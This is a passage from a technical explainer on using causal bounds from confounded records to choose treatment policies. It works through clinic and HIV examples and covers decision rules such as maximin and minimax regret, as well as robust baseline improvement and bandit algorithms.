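Han also applied the method to 9,223 disadvantaged people in the United States, combining a randomised trial of job training with data on schooling. The first treatment was a high-school diploma, with the number of high schools per square mile as its instrument. The second was job training, with random assignment as its instrument. When the goal was to raise the chance of above-median earnings after the programme, the method narrowed the possible best regimes to two. Both gave training only to people with low earlier earnings, but they differed in whether everyone would first get a diploma.

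When the goal also included earnings before the programme, every regime except diplomas for everyone was ruled out as the best. This result no longer held when Han dropped the school instrument. That instrument is the more doubtful of the two because areas with many schools may also have different job markets. The ranking also treats the estimated frequencies as exact. Han describes how to build a confidence set for the best regime, and that set could contain more regimes than the ranking leaves.

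### Records from several decision-makers

Suppose a second doctor at the clinic sees the same kind of patients and also treats half of them, but reserves the drug for the sickest, and only 20% of the treated patients recover. From this doctor's records, the recovery rate if everyone took the drug is between 0.10 and 0.60. From the first doctor's records, it is between 0.30 and 0.80. The rate is the same for both doctors' patients, so it must lie in both intervals, between 0.30 and 0.60. The doctor acts as an instrument because which doctor a patient sees changes their chance of treatment.

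The 2024 workshop paper *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders*, by Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, applies this to rewards and next states under a memoryless confounder. For each state and action, it keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across the logs. The resulting set of models is still rectangular, so backward induction works.

With a single log of K actions and outcomes between 0 and 1, the widths of the intervals in a state always add up to K − 1. The more often a decision-maker takes one action, the narrower its interval and the wider the others. Azizi and colleagues show how combining logs from decision-makers with contrasting habits avoids this tradeoff. In one version of their example, two actions each have a true average reward of 0.5, and one decision-maker takes the first action 90% of the time while the other takes it 10% of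 the time. The first decision-maker's log gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.56 for the first action, and the second's gives 0.44 to 0.54 for the second action. These widths add up to 0.2, compared with 1 for either log alone.

An action, good or bad, has a narrow interval only if some decision-maker used it often. The number of specialised decision-makers needed to get narrow intervals for every action therefore grows with the number of actions.

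Azizi and colleagues tested the intervals in three simulated tasks by giving them to an agent that then kept learning from its own experiments. The agent lost less reward when its two logs came from contrasting policies than when both came from similar, near-optimal ones. In a small task where a hidden switch reverses the effects of the actions, the contrasting logs were enough to identify the best policy without new experiments. Each log contained 50,000 transitions, and they treat the limits as exact, so these tests don't show how well the method works with sparse data.

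Taking the overlap of the intervals is justified only if the decision-makers faced the same mix of hidden conditions. It would be wrong if the clinic sent its hardest cases to the more experienced doctor, unless the records included what made those cases hard.

### A small trial within the records

Suppose the clinic assigns the drug at random to 400 patients and 45% of them recover. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate under universal treatment is about 0.40 to 0.50, much narrower than the natural bounds of 0.30 to 0.80. The logged data are still useful, because combining them with the trial shows how the doctor's treated and untreated patients differed, which neither source could show alone. Treated patients who recovered make up 0.30 of the clinic's patients. If 0.45 of all patients would recover on the drug, the untreated half would have recovered on it at a rate of (0.45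 − 0.30) / 0.5 = 0.30. Without the drug, they recovered at a rate of 0.50, so if the estimate of 0.45 is right, the doctor was right on average to withhold the drug from them.

A trial can also be limited to the step that causes the uncertainty. In Alvarez and Ferrando's HIV example, the whole interval for the final CD4 count under treatment at both visits, 140.1 to 156.4, came from not knowing how many patients would have a low viral load after the first treatment. Suppose a trial gave that treatment to 400 randomly chosen patients and ended at the next visit, without waiting for their final counts. If 39% had a low viral load at that visit, the interval would narrow to about 148.5 to 151.7, allowing for the trial's sampling error.

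These calculations assume that the trial's participants resemble the clinic's other patients. Volunteers may be healthier or more willing to take medicine, and a trial at another hospital may involve different care.

### Data from another population

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines sources that each match the target population in only some respects. One of its simpler cases has no hidden confounding and includes a *mediator*, a variable through which the action affects the outcome.

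For example, suppose recovery depends on the drug and a later blood marker in the same way at hospital A as at ours, and the drug affects the marker in the same way at hospital B as at ours. At hospital B, 70% of treated patients reach a low marker level and the rest a high one. At hospital A, treated patients recover 60% of the time with a low level and 20% of the time with a high one. The recovery rate under treatment at our hospital would then be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, which may differ from the rates at both hospitals A and B.

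The result is a single number, but obtaining it requires knowing which relationships the hospitals share. We cannot confirm from the records of hospitals A and B that our patients respond in the same way. When the source data have hidden confounding, including in sequential problems, Liao and colleagues add instruments and proxies and impose further conditions.

### Proxies for the hidden variable

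A *proxy* is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects a hidden confounder. Two suitable proxies are sometimes enough to determine an effect exactly, even though neither reveals the confounder's value for any individual.

In the Λ = 2 model from the previous section, half of the patients have a hidden trait. Patients with the trait are more likely to be treated, and patients without it never recover on the drug. If everyone were treated, 45% would recover, although 60% of the treated patients in the records did. Suppose the clinic also recorded a blood test and a questionnaire, each positive for 80% of patients with the trait and 20% of those without it. The two results are related to each other, to the doctor's choice and to recovery only through the trait.

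Among treated patients with a positive questionnaire, 73.3% have a positive blood test and 80% recover. Among those with a negative questionnaire, the figures are 40% and 30%. The analyst looks for two scores, h₁ for a positive blood test and h₀ for a negative one, whose average equals the recovery rate in both groups:

0.733 h₁ + 0.267 h₀ = 0.80

0.40 h₁ + 0.60 h₀ = 0.30

The solution is h₁ = 1.2 and h₀ = −0.3. These scores average 0.9 for patients with the trait and 0 for those without it, which are the correct recovery rates on the drug, although the scores themselves are not recovery rates. Half of all patients have a positive blood test, so the average score across the clinic is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Liao and colleagues call such a function a *bridge function*, and they estimate bridge functions from systems of equations that may link several data sources.

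This method requires assumptions about variables that nobody recorded. The drug must not affect the blood test, and the questionnaire must have no connection to the blood test or to recovery except through the trait and the treatment. The proxies must also vary enough with the trait, a requirement known as *completeness*. If the trait had three levels, two yes-or-no proxies would generally not be enough. If the proxies barely reflected the trait, the two equations would be almost the same, and small errors in the recorded frequencies would produce large errors in the scores. An analyst who doubts these conditions can still report an interval.

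### An instrument combined with a limit on confounding

*Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines an instrument with Tan's limit Λ. In the paper's hypothetical trial, 30% of people who are not offered the treatment take it, and 45% of those who take it have a good outcome. Among people who are offered the treatment, 70% take it, and 60% of those who take it have a good outcome.

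If Λ is 1.6 in both groups, data from the group without an offer put the share of good outcomes under universal treatment between 0.33 and 0.59, and data from the group with an offer put it between 0.53 and 0.65. These intervals overlap from 0.53 to 0.59. The same calculation for no treatment gives 0.30 to 0.40, so the effect is between 0.13 and 0.29. Using Λ without assuming that the instrument is valid would give an interval of −0.05 to 0.32, and using the instrument alone would give −0.12 to 0.48.

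Intersecting those last two intervals would only return the narrower one, because it lies inside the other. The improvement comes from applying Λ within each group before intersecting the intervals. When outcomes take many values, the groups must have the same outcome distribution under a treatment, not only the same average, so the calculation is more complicated.

In 2008, Oregon held a lottery to decide which uninsured, low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen use the lottery as an instrument to estimate, from data on 22,170 adults, how coverage affected the chance of visiting an emergency department. Assuming no hidden confounding, coverage raises that chance by 15.8 percentage points. The lottery alone gives bounds of −23.5 and 51.3 points. With the lottery and Λ = 1.6, the 95% confidence band runs from 0.05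 to 27.0 points.

The band includes zero once Λ is slightly above 1.6. With two existing methods that use Λ but not the lottery, this happens at smaller values, about 1.38 and 1.49. Using the lottery as an instrument therefore lets the conclusion that coverage increases visits hold under stronger confounding, but the confounding must still be fairly weak. For someone with an even chance of coverage given the recorded information, Λ = 1.6 allows the hidden variable to move that chance only to between 38% and 62%. The analysis also assumes that winning the lottery affected visits only through Medicaid. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen leave treatments over several periods to future work.

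### When the intervals do not overlap

Logged data alone are compatible with any Λ, but records with a valid instrument can set a minimum. In the invented trial, Λ = 1 would mean that the recorded rates are the true ones. The estimated rate of good outcomes under universal treatment would then be 45% from one group's data and 60% from the other's. Both cannot be right, and the intervals for the two groups do not meet until Λ reaches 1.375. In the Oregon data, a statistical test rejected Λ = 1 at the 5% level (p = 0.03) but did not reject Λ = 1.1.

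If the intervals share no value, at least one assumption is false, because the true value would otherwise lie in all of them. The conflict does not show which assumption is false. In the invented trial, either the confounding is stronger than the chosen Λ allows or the instrument is invalid. Similarly, suppose a third doctor at the clinic treated 90% of patients, and 10% of all the doctor's patients took the drug and recovered. The bounds from those records on the recovery rate under universal treatment would be 0.10 and 0.20, while the first doctor's records give 0.30 and 0.80. The doctors may have seen different patients or given the drug in different ways. In Han's method, a conflict appears as a linear program with no solution.

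With finite data, an empty overlap can also arise by chance. Manski and Pepper warn that taking the highest of several estimated lower limits and the lowest of several estimated upper limits tends to make an interval too narrow, so an analyst needs a statistical test before rejecting an assumption. Such tests can miss real conflicts. In one of Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen's simulations, where Λ = 1 was false, the test rejected it in only 24% of runs with 6,000 people and 71% of runs with 24,000.

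## How should a policy be chosen when the bounds overlap?

The intervals for two policies often overlap even after an analyst has added every credible assumption. In the drug example with no extra information, the recovery rate is between 0.30 and 0.80 if everyone takes the drug and between 0.25 and 0.75 if nobody does, but the clinic still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for doing so, which can lead to different choices from the same bounds.

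### When the bounds settle the matter

One policy *interval-dominates* another if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. It is then better in every model that fits the records, so anyone who accepts the assumptions should prefer it. In Alvarez and Ferrando's HIV example, treating at both visits interval-dominates the other three fixed schedules. A policy can also be better in every model even when the intervals overlap, so Han's partial ordering bounds the differences between policies directly.

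Neither comparison helps in the clinic, where the drug's effect could be anything from −0.45 to 0.55. A weaker test, *admissibility*, rejects a decision rule only if another rule does at least as well in every possible model and better in some model. It rejects nothing here, because giving the drug to more patients is better if the effect is positive and worse if it is negative. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves more generally that, with normally distributed estimates, every decision rule is admissible, "no matter how exotic", if the effect is only partially identified. When the effect is point-identified, admissibility does narrow the choice, for example by excluding rules that randomise.

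### Four rules for a single decision

*Maximin*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the policy with the highest worst-case value. The worst cases are 0.30 with the drug and 0.25 without it, so the clinic treats everyone. Giving the drug to a randomly chosen share δ of patients does not improve on this, because the worst case is then 0.25 + 0.05δ, which is highest at δ = 1.

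*Minimax regret* looks at missed opportunities instead. A policy's regret in a given model is its shortfall from the best policy in that model, and the rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose again that a share δ gets the drug. If the drug helps, the clinic loses by not giving it to the others, and this loss is at most 0.55(1 − δ). If the drug harms, the loss is at most 0.45δ. Raising δ shrinks one limit and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

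0.55(1 − δ) = 0.45δ, so δ = 0.55

The clinic therefore gives the drug to 55% of its patients, chosen at random. Its regret is at most about 0.25, compared with 0.45 if it treats everyone and 0.55 if it treats nobody. This is Manski's *fractional rule*. In general, if the effect lies between −l and u, with l and u both positive, the share of patients treated is u / (u + l). Under the natural bounds for an outcome between 0 and 1, u + l is always 1, so the share equals the upper limit on the effect.

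A third rule takes a weighted average of each policy's worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst case. Maximin is the special case α = 1. Treating everyone scores 0.30α + 0.80(1 − α), and treating nobody scores 0.25α + 0.75(1 − α). Treating everyone scores 0.05 higher at any α, so the weight makes no difference in this clinic. It matters when the intervals have different widths.

A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible models and selects the policy with the highest average value. Two numbers are missing from the clinic's records: the rate x at which the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug, and the rate y at which the treated patients would have recovered without it. The effect of the drug is

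(0.30 + 0.5x) − (0.25 + 0.5y) = 0.05 + 0.5(x − y)

An analyst who expects x and y to be equal treats everyone. An analyst who thinks the doctor gave the drug to patients with good prospects might expect x = 0.4 and y = 0.6. The expected effect is then −0.05, so this analyst would treat nobody.

More records of the same kind would not show which analyst is right, so Alvarez and Ferrando reject the Bayesian approach. They object that a subjective prior brings back the kind of assumption the bounds were meant to avoid. But maximin doesn't fully escape the problem. In the clinic, it leads to the same choice a Bayesian would make if certain that x and y are both zero, an assumption few doctors would find plausible.

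### Should identical patients get different treatments?

The fractional rule gives different treatments to patients who look the same in the records. This limits the loss in every model, much as spreading investments limits an investor's loss. If the clinic instead tossed one coin to choose a treatment for everybody, its expected regret would be similar, but it might have the full loss of 0.45 or 0.55. A random split also works as a trial, so the clinic could learn from it which treatment is better.

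The argument against randomizing treatment is that each patient wants the better treatment, and a doctor would have to tell some of them that a random draw decided their care. A clinic that accepts this in a trial, where patients consent, may not accept it as routine policy.

Theorists also disagree about when randomising is necessary. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) shows that, when estimates are normally distributed, the minimax-regret rule randomises if the identified set is large relative to the sampling error but not if it is small. The problem can be pictured as a game against an opponent who knows the clinic's rule and picks the worst model for it. The opponent can't predict the clinic's choice when the estimates are noisy, but can when they are precise, unless the clinic randomises. Collecting more records makes the estimates more precise, so it can make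 randomising necessary.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* adds that several rules may achieve the smallest maximum regret. It proposes the one that randomises least, and gives an example where this rule does better than an established alternative on a finer criterion. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) instead squares the regret, which penalises large losses more heavily, and finds that with finite samples the best rule is always fractional, however small the identified set. The case for randomising thus depends partly on how much one minds a large loss, which is a value judgement.

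### Is maximin too pessimistic?

Saghafian (2021) notes in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that the statistician Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and thought it could lead to absurd conclusions. For example, under the natural bounds, a treatment's worst-case value for an outcome like recovery is the share of all patients who received it and recovered. Maximin therefore selects the treatment with the most recorded recoveries, even if another has a much higher recovery rate.

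Suppose a second clinic has given a new drug to 20% of its patients, and 90% of them recovered. Of the other 80%, 25% recovered. The recovery rate would be between 0.18 and 0.98 if everyone took the drug, and between 0.20 and 0.40 if nobody did.

| Rule | Share treated in the original clinic | Share treated in the clinic with the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 100% | 0% |
| Minimax regret | 55% | 78% |
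| Equal weight on best and worst cases | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian who expects x = y = 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

Under maximin, the second clinic gives up the drug to raise its worst case from 0.18 to 0.20. Under the weighted rule, it would give up the drug only if α were above about 0.97.

Wide bounds cause part of the problem. If the second clinic assumes that the strength of confounding is at most Λ = 2, treating everyone is worth at least 0.82 and treating nobody at most 0.30. Treating everyone then dominates, so all four rules lead to that choice. Maximin is easier to defend when every model in the set is plausible, or when causing harm is much worse than missing a benefit.

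Saghafian prefers the weighted rule and cites the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, who showed that under complete ignorance, a choice satisfying four axioms can depend only on the best and worst cases. The weight α represents the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity, which Saghafian suggests measuring with a questionnaire. Two physicians with the same patient and evidence could therefore choose different treatments. Saghafian considers this an advantage because physicians are more likely to follow advice that fits their preferences. A patient might reasonably object that the physician's taste for risk should not decide the treatment.

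Saghafian's application concerns kidney-transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic. Drugs that prevent organ rejection can cause diabetes, so physicians must balance them against drugs that control blood sugar. The hidden health states persist and respond to treatment, and Saghafian describes them with a "cloud" of candidate models. On more than 63,000 observations, one learning method improved on the physicians' practice by an estimated 10% to 42%, depending on α, and another by 10% to 32%.

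In simulations, both methods performed within 0.6% of an imaginary decision-maker who knew the true model, and middle values of α lost the least. This supports avoiding extreme values of α when an analyst can list good candidate models. The results are less informative about natural bounds, which allow every model that fits the records and so leave much more room for a bad choice of α.

### Keeping current practice

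The clinic can also leave the decisions to its doctor, whose patients recover at a known rate of 0.55. This rate equals the fractional rule's share only by coincidence. Compared with leaving the decisions to the doctor, treating everyone could change the recovery rate by −0.25 to +0.25, and treating nobody could change it by −0.30 to +0.20.

Adding this option changes most of the earlier answers. Under maximin, the clinic keeps its doctor because 0.55 is above both worst cases. With natural bounds and a single decision, maximin always keeps current practice, because every policy's interval contains the value of current practice. Under the weighted rule, the clinic treats everyone only if α is below 0.5. A Bayesian treats everyone only if they expect x to exceed 0.5.

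For minimax regret, suppose the clinic gives the drug to a random share w of patients regardless of the doctor's opinion and leaves the others to the doctor. The regret can be largest in two situations:

- If all the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug, treating everyone would have achieved 0.80. The regret is 0.25(1 − w).
- If none of them would have recovered on the drug, and all the treated patients would have recovered without it, treating nobody would have achieved 0.75. The regret is 0.20 + 0.25w.

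The two are equal at w = 0.1, where the regret is 0.225. Withholding the drug from some patients regardless of the doctor's opinion would increase the maximum regret. So the clinic leaves 90% of its patients to the doctor. If it couldn't defer to the doctor, it would split its patients almost evenly between drug and no drug.

The value of 0.55 holds only while the doctor and the mix of patients stay the same. A computer system that copied only how often the doctor prescribes the drug could do worse.

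### Improving on a baseline rule

Many hospitals already have a written guideline or a default treatment and want to change it only if the change is safe. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, compare each candidate policy π with such a baseline π₀ and select the one with the largest worst-case gain:

maximise over π the minimum over models of V(π) − V(π₀)

Unlike the doctor's own practice, the baseline uses only recorded information, so its value may be uncertain. But the comparison evaluates both policies under the same model, so patients whom they treat alike don't affect the difference in value. Uncertainty about those patients therefore cannot prevent a change that affects others.

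When a policy is chosen by its worst-case gain over a default, the choice can depend on the default. In the original clinic with Λ = 2, the effect of the drug is between −0.175 and 0.325. If the default is no treatment, switching to the drug has a worst-case gain of −0.175, so the clinic stays with no treatment. If the default is the drug, dropping it has a worst-case gain of −0.325, so the clinic stays with the drug. Maximin, which maximises the worst-case value, would select the drug in both cases. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that the two criteria lead to the same policy when Λ = 1, which rules out hidden confounding.

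Kallus and Zhou find the policy by weighting each record by the inverse of the true probability of its treatment. This probability is unknown, but Tan's sensitivity model limits it to a range. The algorithm first finds the weights that make the current policy look worst, which only requires sorting the records and finding a cut-off. It then adjusts the policy to do better against those weights, and repeats both steps.

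If the baseline is among the candidate policies, the best worst-case gain cannot be negative, because the baseline's gain over itself is zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an estimation error that shrinks as the number of records grows. This guarantee holds only if the assumed limit Λ is at least as large as the true one.

#### A test with hormone therapy

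They tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial of hormone replacement therapy in parallel. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among treated women that the organisers stopped the treatment early.

Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 trial participants. The outcome was blood pressure, adjusted by an invented bonus for the therapy's other benefits, and the baseline policy was to treat nobody.

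With a small bonus, ordinary methods did harm, while the robust method avoided harm by staying close to the baseline. With a medium bonus, ordinary methods still did harm, but the robust method improved on the baseline for moderate values of Λ. With a large bonus, treating most women was right, and the robust method did worse than ordinary reweighting because it treated too few. Because the bonus was invented, the results can't be used to decide whom to treat, but they show both the benefit and the drawback of caution on data with real confounding.

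To see what a choice of Λ implies, Kallus and Zhou also suggest training a policy for each of several values and computing its worst-case gain under all the others. In the hormone data, a policy trained with Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was 1.1 or 1.2. One trained with 1.14 appeared safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker. They considered values up to about 1.2 relevant because leaving out any recorded variable, except strong predictors such as age, changed the odds of treatment by at most about that factor.

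They describe Manski's use of minimax regret as highly conservative because it allows arbitrary confounding. Their own bounds are also wider than necessary because the weights are required to average 1 only across all patients, while the true weights must average 1 within every recorded state. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops a sharper method that also covers improvement over a baseline. In its simulations, only this method remained robust as confounding increased.

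#### When can a policy be certain to beat current practice?

*Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability* (Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) uses the doctors' actual performance as the baseline. The chosen policy maximises the worst-case value minus the average outcome in the records. That average is the same for every policy, so subtracting it does not change which policy ranks first. The difference shows whether the policy's guaranteed value is high enough to justify replacing the doctors.

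Natural bounds alone can never provide such a guarantee, so Joshi and colleagues add data from trials that recorded only some of the patients' characteristics. Suppose a hospital wants a policy based on age and blood pressure, but the trial recorded only age. The trial shows what share of patients are old and would do well on the drug. Some of them may have normal blood pressure, but at most

P(old, normal pressure, took the drug, did well) + P(old, normal pressure, did not take the drug)

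The rest must be old patients with high blood pressure who would do well on the drug. This gives a lower bound for that group, which can be higher than the natural bound.

In one constructed example, an action would give a good outcome to everyone in a group that makes up 81% of the population. The logged data alone give a lower bound of 40.5% on this share. Adding data from one trial raises the bound to 76.5%, and adding data from a second trial, which recorded the other characteristic, raises it to 80.5%. The average outcome in the logged data is 50%, so a policy that uses this action for the group is certain to beat current practice once the data from one trial are available.

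The gain was much smaller in their test on the International Stroke Trial, which studied aspirin. They turned trial data into confounded records by selecting patients partly on consciousness and then hiding that variable. The learned policies clearly outperformed the policy that generated the records, but the additional trial data improved them little. Aspirin's effect was small and confined to a narrow range of blood pressures.

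### Choosing actions over many steps

Maximin extends easily to sequences if the set of possible models is rectangular, so that the worst case at one step can be combined with the worst case at any other. Let W(s) at each step be the highest value that some policy can guarantee from state s onwards. After the last decision, this is just the outcome y(s). At earlier steps,

Wₜ(s) = maxₐ min Σ q(s′) Wₜ₊₁(s′)

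where the minimum runs over the possible distributions q of the next state under action a. One can fix the later decisions first because a better guarantee from a later state never lowers the guarantee from an earlier one. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that choosing the maximising action at each state gives a maximin policy. Without hidden confounding, the procedure becomes ordinary Q-learning.

For problems with a reward at every step, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* derives a *causal Bellman optimality equation*. It differs from the equation for a fixed policy in that it assumes the best guaranteed action at every later step:

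Q⁻(s, a) = P(a | s) [m(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q⁻(s′, a′)] + P(not a | s) [L + γ minₛ′ maxₐ′ Q⁻(s′, a′)]

Suppose a policy takes the action with the highest Q⁻ in every state. Q⁻ measures this policy's value in the worst model, so the policy's true value is at least Q⁻. The best policy's true value is at least as high as this policy's. Q⁻ is therefore a valid lower limit for both the best policy and a policy that one can actually use.

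In the recurring illness, Q⁻ is 3 for treating an episode and 2.95 for not treating it. The maximin policy always treats and guarantees a value of 3. The doctor's current practice is worth 5.5, so in the worst case the clinic would do better to let the doctor keep deciding.

A policy's guaranteed value can exceed the value of current practice if the analyst can rule out confounding at some of the steps. In the HIV example, the patients in the records ended with an average CD4 count of 125.1 cells per cubic millimetre. If the assumptions hold, treating at both visits guarantees an average of at least 140.1, an improvement of at least 15.

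### Why minimax regret does not split into steps

Alvarez and Ferrando choose maximin partly because minimax regret makes the rating of each policy depend on the values of all the others. Suppose a patient can either wait or have an operation now that succeeds 50% of the time. Patients who wait can later take an old drug that works 40% of the time or a new drug whose success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

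If the later decision is considered separately, the clinic minimizes its worst-case regret by giving the new drug to only some of the waiting patients. When a share δ of them get it, the clinic's regret is at most 0.6(1 − δ) if the drug always works and 0.4δ if it never does. The larger of these two bounds is smallest when they are equal, which happens when 60% of the waiting patients get the new drug.

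For the plan as a whole, this split is a mistake. Nobody should wait for the old drug, because the operation is better in every model. The best plan is to operate on half of the patients and give the rest the new drug, with a regret of at most 0.25. If the clinic insists on the 60–40 split later, the best it can do is make about 83% of patients wait, with a regret of up to 0.283. The right choice for waiting patients depends on an operation no longer available to them. Working backwards ignores that option, so an analyst who wants the minimax-regret policy generally has to compare complete plans. Maximin doesn't have this problem. It chooses the old drug over the new one, with a worst-case value of 0.4, and then correctly prefers the operation.

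### A rule that changes one group's treatment

Alvarez and Ferrando's hypothetical biomarker clinic, used earlier to illustrate bounds on the next state, shows how the choice of rule affects treatment. Patients receive standard or intensive treatment at each of two visits. A low final biomarker level is worth 1, a medium level 0.5 and a high level 0. At the start, 20% of patients are at the low level, 50% at the medium level and 30% at the high level. A memoryless confounder may affect the first treatment and the level at the second visit, but there is no confounding afterwards.

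The calculation starts at the second visit, where the records determine the best action. Patients at the low and medium levels should get standard treatment, and those at the high level should get intensive treatment. The low, medium and high levels then have values of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.40.

At the first visit, the naive value of a treatment averages these numbers using the recorded frequencies of the next level. For the worst case, everyone who did not receive the treatment moves to the high level, worth 0.40, so

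worst case = P(a | s) × naive value + P(not a | s) × 0.40

| Starting level | Treatment | Share who received it | Naive value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Standard | 60% | 0.623 | 0.534 |
| Low | Intensive | 40% | 0.550 | 0.460 |
| Medium | Standard | 30% | 0.683 | 0.485 |
| Medium | Intensive | 70% | 0.615 | 0.551 |
| High | Standard | 10% | 0.433 | 0.403 |
| High | Intensive | 90% | 0.488 | 0.479 |

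The naive and maximin rules both select standard treatment at the low level and intensive treatment at the high level. They differ only at the medium level, where standard treatment has the higher naive value but intensive treatment has the better worst case. Because only 30% of medium-level patients received standard treatment, its worst case is 0.198 below its naive value, compared with a drop of 0.065 for intensive treatment. If more than about 43% of these patients had received standard treatment, with the same recorded results, both rules would have selected it.

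Averaged over the starting levels, the naive rule has an estimated value of 0.612 and a worst case of 0.493. The maximin rule has an estimated value of 0.578 and a worst case of 0.526. Choosing maximin raises the worst case by 0.033 but lowers the value by 0.034 if there was no hidden confounding. These figures don't establish which rule is actually better, because the intervals for the two rules overlap.

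Minimax regret would give yet another answer. The second visit is free of confounding, so one can apply the fractional rule separately at each starting level. Standard treatment would go to 61% of patients at the low level, 51% at the medium level and 68% at the high level. Its share is largest at the high level even though both its naive value and its worst case are lower than those of intensive treatment there. Only 10% of those patients received standard treatment, so its best case is far higher, at 0.718 against 0.514. Minimax regret can therefore favour a treatment for being rarely used, which counts against it under maximin.

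The clinic could also leave the first treatment to its doctors and apply the best rule only at the second visit, an option Alvarez and Ferrando do not consider. The records show how often patients reach each level under the doctors' own first decisions, so averaging the naive values, weighted by the shares in the table, gives exactly 0.581 regardless of the confounding. That is well above the 0.526 the maximin rule guarantees, so a cautious clinic would change only the second decision.

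## How can bounds help an agent that is still able to experiment?

The clinic in the previous section had to choose a policy from its records alone. If it can also try treatments on new patients, those trials are free of confounding, because the clinic assigns the treatment by a rule it knows. But some patients may get the worse treatment during the trials. The clinic can reduce that harm if it uses its old records carefully.

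The simplest version of this problem is a *multi-armed bandit*, in which a learner, or *agent*, repeatedly picks one of several actions and there is no state. *Regret* here means the total reward lost while learning, compared with taking the best action every time. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each action an optimistic estimate:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

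where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the agent has taken the action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A rarely tried action has a large bonus, so the agent eventually returns to it.

### Why treating the records as trials misleads the agent

An agent that counts each logged record as one more trial can be led to favor the worse treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues test this use of logged data on the clinic from the first section, where the patients' ages are hidden. Treatment 0 would cure 40% of all patients and treatment 1 would cure 30%, but the recorded recovery rates are 0% and 37.5%.

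Suppose the agent starts with 5,000 records, about 1,000 of them for treatment 0. Its estimate for treatment 0 is zero plus a bonus that is still below 0.14 after 10,000 new patients, while its estimate for treatment 1 stays above roughly 0.30. The agent therefore never tries treatment 0, and about 1,000 patients who could have recovered do not. By the formula, the bonus would reach 0.30 only after more than 10¹⁹ patients. In Bareinboim and colleagues' simulation, the bias towards treatment 1 lasted through all 10,000 rounds, while an agent that ignored the records identified the better treatment after a few trials.

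The natural bounds from the same records put the recovery rate under treatment 0 between 0 and 0.80. This interval is wide, but it contains the true rate. If the assumptions behind the bounds hold, only sampling error can make them exclude the true rate.

### Clipping the optimistic estimates

Zhang and Bareinboim proposed an algorithm in 2017 that uses the records only through such bounds:

1. Compute causal bounds on the average reward of each action.
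2. Discard any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.
3. In each round, compute the UCB estimates from the agent's own trials. Lower any estimate that exceeds the action's upper bound to that bound, and raise any estimate that is below the lower bound.
4. Take the action with the highest clipped estimate.

The second step never discards an action when the intervals are natural bounds from a single log, because those intervals always overlap. It can discard actions when further assumptions narrow the bounds. Bareinboim and colleagues' version omits the step and loses nothing, because an action that the step would discard can never have the highest clipped estimate.

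Clipping can help even when the intervals overlap. The table below compares two versions of the clinic. The last two rows give the theoretical limits on regret over 10,000 patients, though actual regret is usually lower.

| | Treatment 1 cures 10% | Treatment 1 cures 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True recovery rate under treatment 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bounds for treatment 0 | 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Bounds for treatment 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
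| Limit on regret without the bounds | 247 | 737 |
| Limit on regret with the bounds | 1.3 | 737 |

In the first version, the estimate for treatment 1 can never exceed 0.30. The agent starts with treatment 0 and switches only if treatment 0's estimate falls below 0.30, which is unlikely because its true rate is 0.40. In the second version, the estimate for treatment 1 can be as high as 0.50. As the bonus for treatment 0 shrinks, its estimate falls towards 0.40, so the agent eventually has to test treatment 1, although the bound can delay those tests.

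Bareinboim and colleagues found the same in simulations. With 5,000 records, the agent settled on treatment 0 almost immediately in the first version, but in the second its regret was virtually the same as without the records.

### When can the records rule an action out?

The limit on regret generally contains a term 8 ln T / Δ for each inferior action, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is how far the action's value falls below the best action's. Causal bounds remove this term for every action whose upper bound is below the best action's true value. They never add a term, so valid bounds cannot worsen the guarantee.

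For a yes-or-no outcome, the natural upper bound on an action's success rate is 1 minus the share of all people who took the action and failed. The records therefore save experiments only if the share of people who took the inferior action and failed is larger than the share who would fail if everyone took the best action. The first version of the clinic meets this condition, because 70% of patients received treatment 1 and did not recover, while 60% would not recover if everyone received treatment 0. The second version does not, because only 50% received treatment 1 and did not recover.

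This condition is hard to meet when there are many actions. If a doctor used ten doses equally often, every upper bound would be at least 0.90, so the natural bounds would help only if the best dose cured more than 90% of patients. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a case study in emotion regulation through mobile health, also describes such bounds as usually loose. It tightens them by assuming the distribution of the hidden variable is known. For example, an analyst might know from a survey how common a trait is, even if the log doesn't show who has it. The resulting bounds are on each action's conditional value at risk, for an agent that wants to avoid very bad outcomes.

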